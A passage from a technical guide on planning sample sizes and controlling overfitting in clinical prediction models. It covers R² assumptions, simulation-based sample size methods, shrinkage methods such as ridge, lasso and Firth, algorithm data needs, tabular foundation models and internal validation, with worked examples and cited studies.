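The best source for the R² is an earlier model for the same outcome in similar patients. If another team has tested that model on new patients, researchers can use the R² from that test without adjustment. They need to shrink an R² from the model's own development data before using it. Many papers report only an AUC, but researchers can convert it to an approximate R² if they know how common the outcome is. When in doubt, they should choose a low value. An R² borrowed from a small, overfitted study will be too high, which will make the new study too small.

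Using a stricter target slope of 0.95 instead of 0.9 in the running example would more than double the number of patients needed, from about 6,200 to about 13,100.

### Checking the formula against published studies

Yamada, Kagiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of 1-year mortality in older patients with heart failure*, used a registry of 9,700 patients from 96 Japanese institutions, of whom 1,601 died within a year. The registry already existed, so they used the formula to check whether it was large enough. With 77 candidate features, an R² of 0.09 and a target slope of 0.9, they needed 7,309 patients. The arithmetic is right:

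77 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.1)) = 7,309

Their assumed R² looks conservative, since the final AUC of 0.76 implies a somewhat higher value. They counted one parameter per feature, which is probably too few for features with several categories, such as the cause of heart failure. But 9,700 patients would support about 102 parameters, so they had room for some extra ones.

The bigger difficulty is that the model was built with XGBoost, a boosting method, and the formula can't count its effective parameters. The calculation shows that the registry was large enough for a logistic regression with 77 parameters, but not whether it was large enough for XGBoost. The AUC of 0.76 came from institutions that were not in the training data, which is fairly reassuring about how well the model ranks patients by risk but not about its calibration.

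In a smaller study, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of digital physicalomics and dual-fluid metabolomics flux ratios*, trained a model to detect diabetic kidney disease on 282 people, 100 of whom had it. The candidates included blood-to-urine ratios for a panel of 45 metabolites, along with measurements of the colour and foam of the urine. With an R² of 0.25, even a model limited to 15 parameters from the start would need 461 patients:

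15 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.25/0.9)) = 461

At that R², 282 people are enough for only nine parameters. Counting all 45 ratios as candidate parameters raises the required sample size to almost 1,400. An R² of 0.40 would better match the AUC of 0.90 that Zhang and colleagues report for these 282 people, but the model would still need about 770.

### When the formula asks for too few patients

The formula relies on the shrinkage approximation, which becomes too optimistic when a model separates patients very well. Pavlou and colleagues propose correcting for this by entering a lower AUC than researchers expect.

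To find the lower value, they simulate a large population in which the true model has the expected AUC. They then fit linear discriminant analysis, an older method that assumes the features are normally distributed within each outcome group. When the AUC is high, that assumption fails and the coefficients come out too small. The shortfall is similar to the error in the shrinkage formula, so they find the AUC that these smaller coefficients imply and use it to calculate R². For example, with ten features and 10% of patients having the event, an expected AUC of 0.85 becomes 0.804.

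They tested the correction by simulation, again with ten features and 10% of patients having the event. The target slope was 0.9, and the table gives the median slope that the models achieved in new patients:

| Expected AUC | Patients, original formula | Slope achieved | Patients, corrected | Slope achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,880 | 0.895 | 2,070 | 0.906 |
| 0.75 | 1,160 | 0.890 | 1,350 | 0.906 |
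| 0.80 | 760 | 0.874 | 960 | 0.900 |
| 0.85 | 520 | 0.851 | 740 | 0.893 |
| 0.90 | 360 | 0.803 | 590 | 0.881 |

At an AUC of 0.90, the original formula gives only 3.6 events per parameter, and the models clearly miss the target. The correction removes most of the shortfall. At 0.75, the AUC in the running example, models sized with the original formula miss the target only slightly. With 20 features, the correction increases the required sample size by about 19% at that AUC. A similar increase would raise the number of patients needed in the running example from about 6,200 to about 7,300.

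Even if the average slope is exactly 0.9, an individual model's slope may differ, because it depends on the cohort used to build the model. Pavlou and colleagues call a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 acceptable. They simulated models with an AUC of 0.70 in a population where 10% had the event, using just enough patients for a median slope of 0.9. The slope was acceptable in 73% of models with 12 features but only 54% of models with four.

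The simpler model does worse because the sample-size formula gives a smaller cohort when there are fewer parameters, about 750 patients for four features against about 2,300 for 12. Both models have the same median slope, but with smaller cohorts the slope varies more from one to the next. Pavlou and colleagues' approximate formula puts the SD of the slope at about 0.15 with four features and 0.09 with 12. In a cohort of fixed size, using fewer parameters still reduces overfitting. Researchers would need 2.7 times as many patients to give the four-feature model an 80% chance of an acceptable slope. With 18 or more features, the sample-size formula gives a number similar to that needed for an 80% chance.

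In the running example, the same approximation gives only about a 20% to 25% chance of an acceptable slope with all 50 parameters and 3,000 patients. With 24 parameters, the chance rises to between 70% and 80%.

Pavlou and colleagues also checked their method on real data from 16,679 patients who had heart valve surgery, of whom 7% died in hospital. They calculated that a model with 11 features needed 2,250 patients for a median slope of 0.9 and 2,740 for an 80% chance of an acceptable slope. They then repeatedly drew cohorts of each size, fitted the model and tested it on the remaining patients. The results roughly matched both targets.

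Shrinking the coefficients helps, but only modestly in small cohorts. With six features and the standard sample size, it raised the chance of an acceptable slope from 60% to 65%. With ten features, it reduced the number of patients needed for an 80% chance from 2,460 to about 2,000. Pavlou and colleagues recommend planning the study as if there would be no shrinkage and then applying it anyway, unless the model has very few features.

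### Simulating the study before running it

Formulas work for regression because statisticians know how its estimates behave. For a random forest or a neural network, researchers can instead simulate the planned study many times. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, set out a ten-step method for doing this, which comes down to the following:

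1. List the candidate features and find or create a dataset in which they vary together as they do in the target population.
2. Write down a reference model to serve as the truth, based on earlier research. Features of unknown value get no effect, which is the cautious assumption.
3. Create a population of at least 100,000 people and use the reference model to give each one a true risk. Draw each person's outcome at random from that risk.
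4. Draw a development sample of the planned size and build a model from it exactly as planned, including any feature selection and tuning. Measure how the model performs in the large population.
5. Repeat step 4 about 1,000 times, and then try other sample sizes.

The repetitions give the average performance and the chance that a single study will reach its target. They also give the instability of each patient's prediction, which is how much the predicted risk would change with another sample of the same size.

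The paper's example is a model for complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. It has nine features and ten parameters, and 68% of the women had a complication. The reference model had an AUC of 0.76. The standard formula asks for 456 women, of whom about 310 would have a complication and 146 would not. With that sample size, the methods compared as follows:

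| Method | Average slope (95% range) | Chance of a slope from 0.9 to 1.1 | Average AUC | Average width of the 95% range for one woman's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.14) | 36% | 0.75 | 25 points |
| Logistic regression, all coefficients shrunk equally | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.32) | 46% | 0.74 | 24 points |
| Ridge | 1.10 (0.82 to 1.50) | 45% | 0.74 | 22 points |
| Bayesian ridge | 1.00 (0.74 to 1.35) | 50% | 0.74 | 24 points |
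| Lasso | 0.99 (0.76 to 1.33) | 53% | 0.74 | 24 points |
| Bayesian lasso | 0.89 (0.67 to 1.16) | 39% | 0.74 | 25 points |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 1.63 (1.26 to 2.09) | 0% | 0.72 | 21 points |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.71) | 0% | 0.69 | 52 points |
| Gradient boosting, deep trees | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.25) | 0% | 0.67 | 88 points |

Ridge regression shrinks coefficients without dropping any features. The Bayesian versions set the amount of shrinkage through prior assumptions instead of cross-validation, which tests different amounts on held-back parts of the data.

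Ordinary logistic regression came close to the slope of 0.9 that the formula is designed to achieve, but only about a third of the models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. A typical woman's predicted risk could vary by 25 percentage points depending on which 456 women were in the study. Bayesian ridge would need about 1,000 women for a 90% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15.

The tree-based methods did much worse, but the test favoured regression because the true model was a logistic regression without interactions. The trees' extra flexibility could only pick up noise, and the deep-tree settings were extreme for such a small sample. In a population with strong interactions, the gap would probably be smaller. The results still show that the same 456 women can be nearly enough for one method and far too few for another. The random forest with shallow trees gave predictions that were too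 moderate, while the one with deep trees gave predictions that were too extreme.

A method can perform well on average but poorly in individual studies. When Riley and colleagues cut the sample to 75 women, the lasso still had an average slope of 0.95, but the 95% range ran from 0 to 3.18. A slope near zero means the predictions are almost useless for identifying who is at risk, while at a slope of 3 they are far too close to the average.

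The choice of performance measure can make a small study look adequate. Net benefit scores a model by the patients it correctly selects for treatment, minus a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily. With 75 women and treatment for anyone with a risk of at least 50%, ordinary logistic regression kept 88% of the reference model's net benefit, but so did treating everyone. Most women were above the threshold, so the model could add little.

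The method's weak point is the reference model, because researchers have to assume the answer their study is meant to find. Riley and colleagues tested this by drawing the true model at random from four reference models with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.82. For the lasso with 456 women, the chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 barely changed, from 53% to 55%. However, the four models differed only in overall strength, not in the relative weights of the features. Riley and colleagues call for more research on how much the reference model matters.

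Simulating one sample size in Stata on a laptop took about 45 minutes for ridge or lasso and about 100 minutes for their Bayesian versions. In R, the times were about 10 and 30 minutes. A faster approximation for regression works well with 456 women but not with 75, where it gave an average slope of 0.89 for Bayesian ridge, compared with 1.27 from the full simulation.

### Automating the search

*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) introduces pmsims, an R package that automates a similar search. Users specify the type of data, the model, the performance measure and the worst result they would accept. The package adjusts the simulated data until the model performs as expected in very large samples. It then simulates studies of different sizes, concentrating on those near the likely answer, and returns the smallest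 size at which 80% of the models achieve an acceptable result.

They compared it with other methods in three scenarios based on published datasets. The table includes samplesizedev, Pavlou and colleagues' package. Both packages calculated the sample size needed for a high chance of reaching a slope of 0.9 with logistic regression.

| Scenario | Rule of 10 | samplesizedev | pmsims |
|---|---|---|---|
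| 10 features, 6.3% with the event, AUC 0.82 | 1,587 | 940 | 3,510 |
| 44 features, 11% with the event, AUC 0.86 | 4,000 | 5,047 | 4,198 |
| 17 features, 25% with the event, AUC 0.80 | 680 | 1,857 | 1,439 |

The two packages' answers differ almost fourfold in the first scenario, although Shamsutdinova and colleagues describe them as comparable. Across all the methods they tried, the estimates for logistic regression in that scenario ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients. Much of the spread arises because some methods target a good AUC and others a good slope or a small average error. Machine learning methods needed five to ten times as many patients on average. A sample size calculation is therefore hard to judge unless the paper states the model, target and assumptions used.

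### Recruiting in stages and allowing for missing data

Researchers who are still recruiting can rely less on assumptions by fitting the model to the first few hundred patients, estimating its slope and optimism by internal validation, and repeating this as more patients join. It is safer to stop only when the model has met its targets at several checks in a row, because a single good result may be luck. Researchers can also extend the trend to predict how many more patients they will need, but Shamsutdinova and colleagues report that these predictions vary in accuracy.

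Missing data make any of these calculations too optimistic, and there is little guidance on how many patients to add. If researchers analyse only patients with complete records, only those patients count towards the required sample size. In the colon cancer study, 572 of the 812 patients had complete data for the nine chosen features, a loss of 30%. Requiring complete data for all the candidate features would have left the same number or fewer. Filling in missing values with estimates keeps those patients in the analysis, but an estimated blood test carries less information than a measured one. In principle, the simulation method can account for this by deleting values from the simulated data in a realistic pattern and then handling the gaps as the real study would. The pre-eclampsia example did not include missing data, so its sample sizes apply only to complete records.

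## Choosing features and a model when the cohort cannot grow

The example cohort has about half the patients that the standard formula requires for 50 parameters. Researchers who can't recruit more can estimate fewer parameters, shrink the coefficients or choose an algorithm that needs less data.

### Cutting candidates without looking at the outcome

The cohort supports about 24 parameters, so the researchers have to drop or merge enough candidates to save 26.

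Earlier research is the best guide to choosing features and a model. In *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025) recommend reviewing existing models before building another, and breast cancer alone has more than 900. A review shows which features other teams commonly use and may find a model worth updating. Correcting an existing model's intercept and slope means estimating two parameters instead of 50, and 300 events are enough to estimate two well. Earlier results need some scepticism, though, because small studies that chose features by p-value will have exaggerated those features' effects.

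Missing values are another reason to drop a feature. Collins and colleagues advise considering early whether values will be missing when doctors use the model. If few patients in the cohort had a test, its results will probably be missing in practice too. Redundancy is a third reason, since a model rarely needs two features that carry nearly the same information, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit.

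In the running example, the cuts might look like this:

| Change | Parameters saved | Parameters left |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the interaction between age and sex, which no earlier study supports | 3 | 47 |
| Keep the curve for age but use straight lines for the other three curved measurements | 6 | 41 |
| Drop three blood tests that most patients never had | 3 | 38 |
| Keep one measurement from each of three near-duplicate pairs | 3 | 35 |
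| Replace nine yes/no diagnoses with a count of diagnoses | 8 | 27 |
| Score one four-category feature from 1 to 4 | 2 | 25 |
| Drop a yes/no feature that earlier studies found useless | 1 | 24 |

These cuts can remove useful signal. If the lost parameters carried none, the AUC in new patients would rise from 0.73 with all 50 parameters to 0.74, according to the approximation used earlier. If the cuts lowered the achievable R² from 0.07 to 0.06, the AUC would fall to about 0.72, but the calibration slope would still improve from 0.81 to about 0.89. Cutting therefore improves calibration more reliably than ranking, and researchers should start with the candidates least likely to matter.

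Summary scores can save many parameters. Steyerberg, Uno and colleagues examined MMRpredict in *Clinical prediction models cannot be trusted when common modeling approaches are followed*. MMRpredict estimates the chance that a patient with colorectal cancer carries an inherited mutation that causes Lynch syndrome, which raises the risk of several cancers. Its developers had 870 patients, only 38 of them with a mutation. The candidate features that Steyerberg's group could reconstruct needed 37 parameters.

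Many of those parameters described the patient's relatives. For each type of cancer, two parameters covered the number of affected first-degree relatives (none, one, or two or more) and two covered second-degree relatives. Steyerberg and colleagues replaced these four with a single score that counted a second-degree relative as half a first-degree one. After they also merged the ages at diagnosis in a similar way, family history and age needed six parameters instead of 21.

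Researchers drew many samples of 870 patients, each sample containing 38 mutations, from a database of 19,866 patients and tested the models fitted to each sample on the remaining patients. The original strategy, which selected features by p-value and split ages at 50, gave a median AUC of 0.74 and a calibration slope of 0.75. A nine-parameter model specified in advance, with summary scores and unsplit ages, gave a median AUC of 0.836 and a slope of 0.83. Starting from all 37 candidate parameters required 370 events to reach a similar AUC of 0.826.

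Some of that gain came from not splitting ages into groups, which by itself raised the AUC of the refitted MMRpredict model from 0.77 to 0.82 in the full database. The nine-parameter model also came from earlier work that appears to have included some patients from the same laboratory, so the prior knowledge may have suited the test unusually well.

Screening features against the outcome can't reduce the number of candidates from 50 to 24, because rejected features still count as candidates. On average, each useless feature that passes at p < 0.05 adds 5.6 to the model's chi-squared, compared with 1 for a useless feature included without screening. The screen therefore removes 95% of the useless features but only 72% of their noise, and it also discards features with weak but real effects.

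The choice of features is also highly unstable. In 4,601 of Steyerberg and colleagues' samples, stepwise selection produced 2,174 different models, and the most common appeared in only 1.5% of those samples. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* describes earlier resampling studies in which the choice of curve shapes was also unstable, which is a reason to choose those shapes in advance too.

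### Shrinking the coefficients

Uniform shrinkage multiplies every coefficient by the shrinkage factor S = 1 − p / chi-squared, which is about 0.81 for the 50-parameter model.

Ridge and lasso shrink the coefficients during fitting. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients with the highest log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted risks fit the outcomes. Ridge and lasso subtract a penalty for large coefficients and maximise what remains:

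Ridge: log-likelihood − λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

Lasso: log-likelihood − λ × (sum of absolute coefficients)

A larger λ means more shrinkage. Researchers usually choose it by cross-validation, keeping the λ whose predictions fit held-back patients best.

The effect is easy to work out for uncorrelated features measured in SDs. In the example cohort, the information about each coefficient (1 divided by its squared standard error) is about 3,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 270. Ridge multiplies the coefficient by 270 / (270 + 2λ). Lasso moves it towards zero by λ / 270 and stops if it gets there. With λ at 30 for ridge and 13.5 for lasso, three coefficients would change as follows:

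| Unshrunk coefficient | Uniform, S = 0.81 | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

In this simple case ridge acts almost like uniform shrinkage, but not when features are correlated. Suppose two blood tests have a correlation of 0.9 and unshrunk coefficients of 0.40 and 0. The cohort holds little information about how to divide the effect between them, and ridge changes the coefficients to about 0.24 and 0.12. Lasso tends to keep one test and drop the other, and a different sample could easily reverse the choice.

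Firth's correction has a different purpose. It removes most of the tendency of logistic regression to exaggerate coefficients in small samples, and it has no λ to choose:

Firth: log-likelihood + ½ × log(determinant of the information matrix)

The information matrix measures how precisely the data jointly determine all the coefficients. A patient contributes most to it when their predicted risk is 50%, and almost nothing when it is near 0% or 100%. The added term therefore shifts the coefficients towards values that keep risks away from the extremes, so they stay finite even when some combination of features perfectly separates patients with the event from those without it. But the term also moves the average predicted risk towards 50%. In a model with no features, it is the same as adding half an event and half a non-event, so 6 events in 200 patients would give a risk of 3.2% instead of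 3%. Re-estimating the intercept corrects this shift.

Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, compared these methods in a cohort much like the example after its cuts. They took a random 2,590 intensive care patients from a database in which 11.5% died in hospital, and fitted 23 parameters. That was exactly the minimum sample size by the standard formula. They estimated the slope in new patients by resampling:

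| Method | Calibration slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Firth's correction | 0.92 (0.78 to 1.06) |
| Uniform shrinkage, from the formula | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.16) |
| Uniform shrinkage, from resampling | 1.02 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Lasso | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.12) |
| Ridge | 1.06 (0.91 to 1.21) |
| Lasso, one-standard-error rule | 1.40 (1.14 to 1.67) |
| Ridge, one-standard-error rule | 1.83 (1.53 to 2.13) |

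The AUC was 0.73 or 0.74 for every method, so shrinkage affected only calibration. Firth's correction removed little of the overfitting. The methods in the last two rows use a common rule for choosing λ, which takes the largest penalty whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. This rule caused far too much shrinkage here.

### How reliable is the amount of shrinkage?

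Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues tested how well shrinkage works when researchers estimate S or λ from the development data (*Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, 2020). They simulated 60 scenarios with 3 to 50 events per variable, built models from 1,000 samples in each scenario, and tested every model on a million new patients. Shrinkage improved the calibration slope on average but often made it vary more from sample to sample. Except with Firth's correction, the estimated shrinkage was typically too weak in the samples that needed the most shrinkage.

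The 50-parameter example shows how this happens. Its chi-squared averages about 268. If chance makes the useful features look stronger than they are and raises the chi-squared to 298, the formula gives a shrinkage factor of 0.83, but the correct factor is 0.78. If chance hides part of the signal in another cohort and lowers the chi-squared to 238, the formula gives 0.79, but the correct factor is 0.85. Both chi-squared values are about one SD from the average, so chance variation of this size is ordinary.

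Shrinkage can even make calibration worse. Van Calster and colleagues describe an ovarian cancer model whose developers considered 52 parameters with only 191 malignant tumours. In 312 held-back patients its slope was 1.09, so the predictions were slightly too moderate already. Multiplying the coefficients by the formula's factor of 0.89 would have taken the slope to 1.22. (Only 75 of those patients had a malignant tumour, so the 1.09 is itself uncertain.)

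Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, used resampling to measure the uncertainty in the shrinkage factor for a model that predicted blood pressure from seven features. With 262 patients, the estimate was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With 50 patients, the estimate was 0.78 and the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21, which includes both halving the coefficients and enlarging them. They also simulated yes/no outcomes with 20 features, only five of them useful. In the smallest samples, with 100 patients and 50 events, some methods produced slopes anywhere from about 0 to 5.

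The shrinkage factor was much less uncertain when the features predicted the outcome very well. A model of children's lung capacity explained 81% of the variation, and even with 20 children the interval for its shrinkage factor was only about 0.9 to 1.1. Models for yes/no outcomes rarely fit nearly as well.

In 2012, Ambler and colleagues suggested that penalties such as ridge and lasso might, with care, support a model with only 2.5 events per variable. Riley and colleagues responded to such advice in 2021 by recommending these methods mainly for cohorts that are already large enough, where there is little overfitting to correct.

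That is a good argument against relying on shrinkage to make up for a small cohort, but a weak one against using it. Without shrinkage, the calibration slope is too low on average and still varies from sample to sample. In Martin and colleagues' simulations at the minimum sample size, uniform shrinkage estimated by resampling consistently brought slopes closer to 1 than no shrinkage did, even after allowing for the variation between samples. Lasso and ridge were usually slightly worse than no shrinkage on that measure, although their average slopes were better. Repeating the cross-validation 100 times with different random splits made the penalty λ more stable. For the example cohort, the safest course is to cut to about 24 parameters and then apply moderate shrinkage, because keeping all 50 would make the model depend much more on an uncertain correction.

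### How much data different algorithms need

*Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* compared how five kinds of model perform as the sample size grows. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg started with three cohorts: 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied each cohort between 6 and 20 times to make a large artificial population, then fitted all five kinds of model to each population. They used each fitted model in turn to generate new outcomes, so that every method was tested on outcomes generated by its own kind of model. Finally, they refitted all five methods to samples of increasing size.

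The AUC of logistic regression levelled off at roughly 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (which find the boundary that best separates patients with and without the event) often still had optimism above 0.01 at more than 200 events per variable. In the head and neck cohort, random forests needed 850 events per variable to get below 0.01, and did so only when another random forest had generated the outcomes.

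Despite their high optimism, the random forests had about the same AUC as logistic regression in new patients. Their optimism was high because a forest's AUC in its own training patients is misleadingly high. The test populations also contained copies of the patients used for fitting, with the same features but newly drawn outcomes. This probably helped the flexible methods, which can learn a particular patient's risk during fitting and apply it to the copies.

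Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, used 16 datasets with at least 70,000 patients each, although eight of these were synthetic enlargements of smaller ones. They measured how many patients each algorithm needed to come within 0.02 of the AUC it reached on the full dataset. The last column counts the datasets in which 3,000 patients, the size of the example cohort, would have been enough:

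| Algorithm | Median patients needed | Average events per variable | 3,000 patients enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 11 | 15 of 16 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 231 | 6 of 16 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 | 205 | 2 of 16 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 342 | 1 of 16 |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the flexible methods because it judged each algorithm against its own best result. On the full datasets, XGBoost's AUC averaged 0.028 higher than logistic regression's. In a dataset on breast tumours, XGBoost reached 0.777 and logistic regression 0.682, so XGBoost could fall well short of its own best and still rank patients better. However, only three of the 16 datasets had a gap of 0.05 or more. Silvey and Liu also left the flexible methods at their default settings, and tuning might have reduced the number of patients those methods needed.

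For logistic regression, each extra feature raised the number of patients needed by about 5%. At that rate, removing ten features would reduce the requirement by about 40%.

Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, argue by contrast that the standard regression formula should not set the minimum for ensemble methods because it greatly overestimates how many patients they need. They tuned random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM (another boosting method) on samples from 13 large health datasets, and built a calculator to predict how many patients each method would need. In a Canadian COVID-19 dataset, LightGBM needed 670 patients to reach their target. Their calculator predicted 450, and the regression formula gave 19,168.

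Much of the disagreement comes from the calculator's target, which is 85% of the AUC reached on the full dataset. If the full data give 0.80, a model passes at 0.68. In the running example the best achievable AUC is 0.75, so a model would pass at 0.64. By the earlier approximation, even the version with 300 patients, 30 events and 50 parameters would pass, with an AUC of 0.65 in new patients. The regression formula is designed for good calibration, which isn't part of the calculator's target.

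The calculator's estimates for LightGBM at this target were also imprecise, typically too high or too low by a factor of more than three. Mitsakakis and colleagues do show that counting parameters can give a badly wrong sample size for tree-based models. For a Washington state hospital dataset with 11,000 parameters, mostly categories, the regression formula gave a required sample size of 662,957 patients, but LightGBM reached the lenient target with 1,410.

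Even for penalised regression, the last improvements in AUC take a lot of data. John, Kors and colleagues (2020), in *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?*, fitted 17,248 lasso models for 81 prediction problems in three American insurance databases. Each model had at least 60,000 candidate features. To each series of results they fitted a curve:

AUC = (1 − a) − b × (number of events)^−c

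Here 1 − a is the AUC the model would eventually reach, and b and c describe how quickly it gets there. Models typically needed 78.5% fewer events than the full training data contained to come within 0.02 of the full-data AUC, but only 9.5% fewer to come within 0.001. The number of events predicted the curve's shape better than the number of patients did, which supports counting events.

These results are not very reassuring for small studies. In the database with the fewest events, a typical hypertension outcome had 2,666 events, 80% of which were used for training. Cutting those training events by 78.5% still leaves about 460, more than the example cohort has. The median model at that tolerance kept 181 features, compared with 588 for the full data.

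With 300 events, penalised regression is the sensible default. A boosted model is worth considering if earlier research suggests strong interactions or sharply curved effects, but the cohort may be too small for the model to learn them.

### Models trained in advance

Tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks, might avoid this problem because they have already been trained on millions of simulated data tables. A researcher supplies the development data as input, and the network returns a risk for each new patient without fitting any coefficients to the cohort. TabPFN was the first to be widely used. These models need no tuning and do well on small datasets in public benchmarks.

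In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) cites early clinical studies in which TabPFN ranked patients at least as well as logistic regression and boosting. Some studies also found its predicted risks well calibrated, though less so when the outcome was rare. These results matter because real patients' features may combine in ways that a simulation leaves out. But nobody knows a real patient's true risk, so these studies must judge calibration from noisy outcomes.

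Ebrahim avoided this problem by simulating patients with known risks, and registered the analysis plan in October 2026, before the main run. The study compared three pretrained models (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) against Firth regression with a corrected intercept. The 48 main scenarios combined cohorts of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients with event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% and four kinds of relationship between features and risk, including curves and interactions. Every scenario had eight features, and the best possible AUC was about 0.80.

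The main measure was the average gap between the predicted risks and the true risks of patients with those predictions. Before the run, Ebrahim set the smallest meaningful difference at 1 percentage point, or 0.3 points when the event rate was 3%. TabPFN-3.5 matched Firth regression in 44 scenarios and beat it in four. Mitra-v2 matched it in 44 and beat it in two, with two unclear. TabICLv2 matched it in 40, beat it in four and lost in four. All the wins over Firth regression were in scenarios with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. Firth regression was badly overfitted in those scenarios, with a median slope of 0.53 when the true relationship was linear. TabPFN-3.5's advantage was 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points, which is substantial when the average risk is 3%.

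The margins for "matched" were so wide that in 12 scenarios even the true risks counted only as matching Firth regression.

A stricter test measured how often a single cohort of 3,000 produced a well-calibrated model. To qualify, a model needed a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, a calibration intercept (the average error on the log odds scale) within 0.1 of zero, and an average predicted risk within 1 percentage point of the true value, or within 0.3 points when the event rate was 3%.

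| Event rate | Firth, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
| 10% | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
| 30% | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

The middle row has the same number of patients and events as the running example but only eight features, and Firth regression still failed in about a quarter of cohorts. TabICLv2's poor results were largely due to a default setting that makes its predictions more extreme. When Ebrahim changed that setting, TabICLv2's success rate at the 10% event rate rose to between 62% and 71%.

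The pretrained models did better in a second part of the study, which drew 1,000 designs at random with between 4 and 30 features. They beat Firth regression by more than 1 percentage point in 25% to 38% of the designs, mostly small cohorts with many features, and never lost by that much. With 3,000 patients, the random designs suggested that the pretrained models would do slightly worse. The two parts of the study disagreed, and the plan had specified that the second would take precedence in that case. The paper's title is therefore slightly too negative about pretrained models for researchers with small cohorts and many features. But Firth's correction shrinks coefficients very little, so beating it by a modest amount doesn't show that a pretrained model would beat ridge.

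Results on real data were similar. With 200 patients, TabPFN-3.5's calibration error for predicting death within 14 days of a stroke was 2.4 percentage points lower than Firth regression's. The difference shrank to 0.05 points with 3,000 patients.

Ebrahim also tested whether re-estimating a model's intercept and slope on extra patients would improve its predictions. For models built on 500 patients, recalibrating on 100 others made calibration worse. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, TabPFN-3.5's average error rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, because 100 patients include only about ten events. Recalibrating on 500 patients left these models about the same or slightly better, and it helped most where the original model was poor. For Firth regression built on 200 patients with a 3% event rate, recalibrating on 500 cut the error from 1.9 points to 0.8. But for models built on 3,000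 patients, recalibrating on 500 more from the same population added 0.4 to 1.1 points of error for Firth regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2. Researchers with the example cohort would have to take those 500 patients out of their own 3,000, so they should use all 3,000 to build the model.

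## Estimating optimism from the development data

For the example cohort with all 50 parameters, the rough calculation gave an apparent AUC of 0.77 and an AUC of 0.73 in new patients. It assumed uncorrelated features, a known amount of signal and no feature selection. Real studies rarely meet those conditions, so researchers use internal validation to estimate the optimism from their own data.

### Holding back a test set

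The simplest method is a random split, in which researchers build the model on perhaps 70% of the patients and test it on the other 30%. In the example cohort, the test set has 900 patients and about 90 events. If the AUC in the test set is 0.73, its 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.79, which covers both a weak model and a good one. The calibration slope has a margin of roughly ±0.2. Halving these margins takes four times as many test patients, which would require a cohort of 12,000.

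The split also makes the model worse. The 2,100 patients left for development have 210 events, or 4.2 per candidate parameter instead of 6. By the earlier formulas, the expected slope falls from 0.81 to 0.75 and the AUC in new patients drops by a little under 0.01. Researchers can avoid this loss by refitting the model to all 3,000 patients, but the test result then describes the discarded model fitted to 2,100.

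Austin and Steyerberg, in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, measured how much splitting the sample worsens estimates of a model's AUC. They used data on 16,237 patients admitted to hospital with heart failure, 32% of whom died within a year, and a model with ten features. At each of 20 sample sizes, from 5 to 100 events per variable, they drew 1,000 samples and compared each method's estimate with the AUC in the patients outside the sample. At 10 events per variable, the apparent AUC averaged 0.763 and the AUC outside the sample averaged 0.725. Splitting the sample in half underestimated the AUC by 0.034 at 5 events per variable and by 0.009 at 20. The split estimates were about as biased and as variable as bootstrap estimates (explained below) from a sample half the size. They also had a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected apparent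 AUC.

A split is easier to defend when the dataset is very large. Collins and colleagues also accept one when a model takes too long to refit hundreds of times, or when data-sharing rules stop researchers from combining two datasets. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) used 9.6 million visits to develop random forests that predict suicide within 90 days of an outpatient mental health visit. A forest trained on half the patients and one trained on all of them both had an AUC of 0.81 in 3.75 million later visits. Holding back half the data therefore did not measurably reduce the AUC, although suicide followed only 710 of the later visits, and the interval for each AUC ran from 0.77 to 0.85.

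### Cross-validation

Cross-validation lets every patient take a turn in the test set. With ten groups, or folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the 3,000 patients at random into ten folds of 300, with about 30 events in each.
2. Build the model on nine folds and measure its AUC in the tenth.
3. Repeat this until every fold has served once as the test set.
4. Average the ten AUCs.
5. Build the final model on all 3,000 patients.

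The test now uses all 300 events. If the ten models behaved like a single fixed model, the margin of error for the AUC would be about ±0.03 instead of ±0.06. Each model is built on 2,700 patients rather than 3,000, which lowers the estimated AUC by about 0.002 in this cohort.

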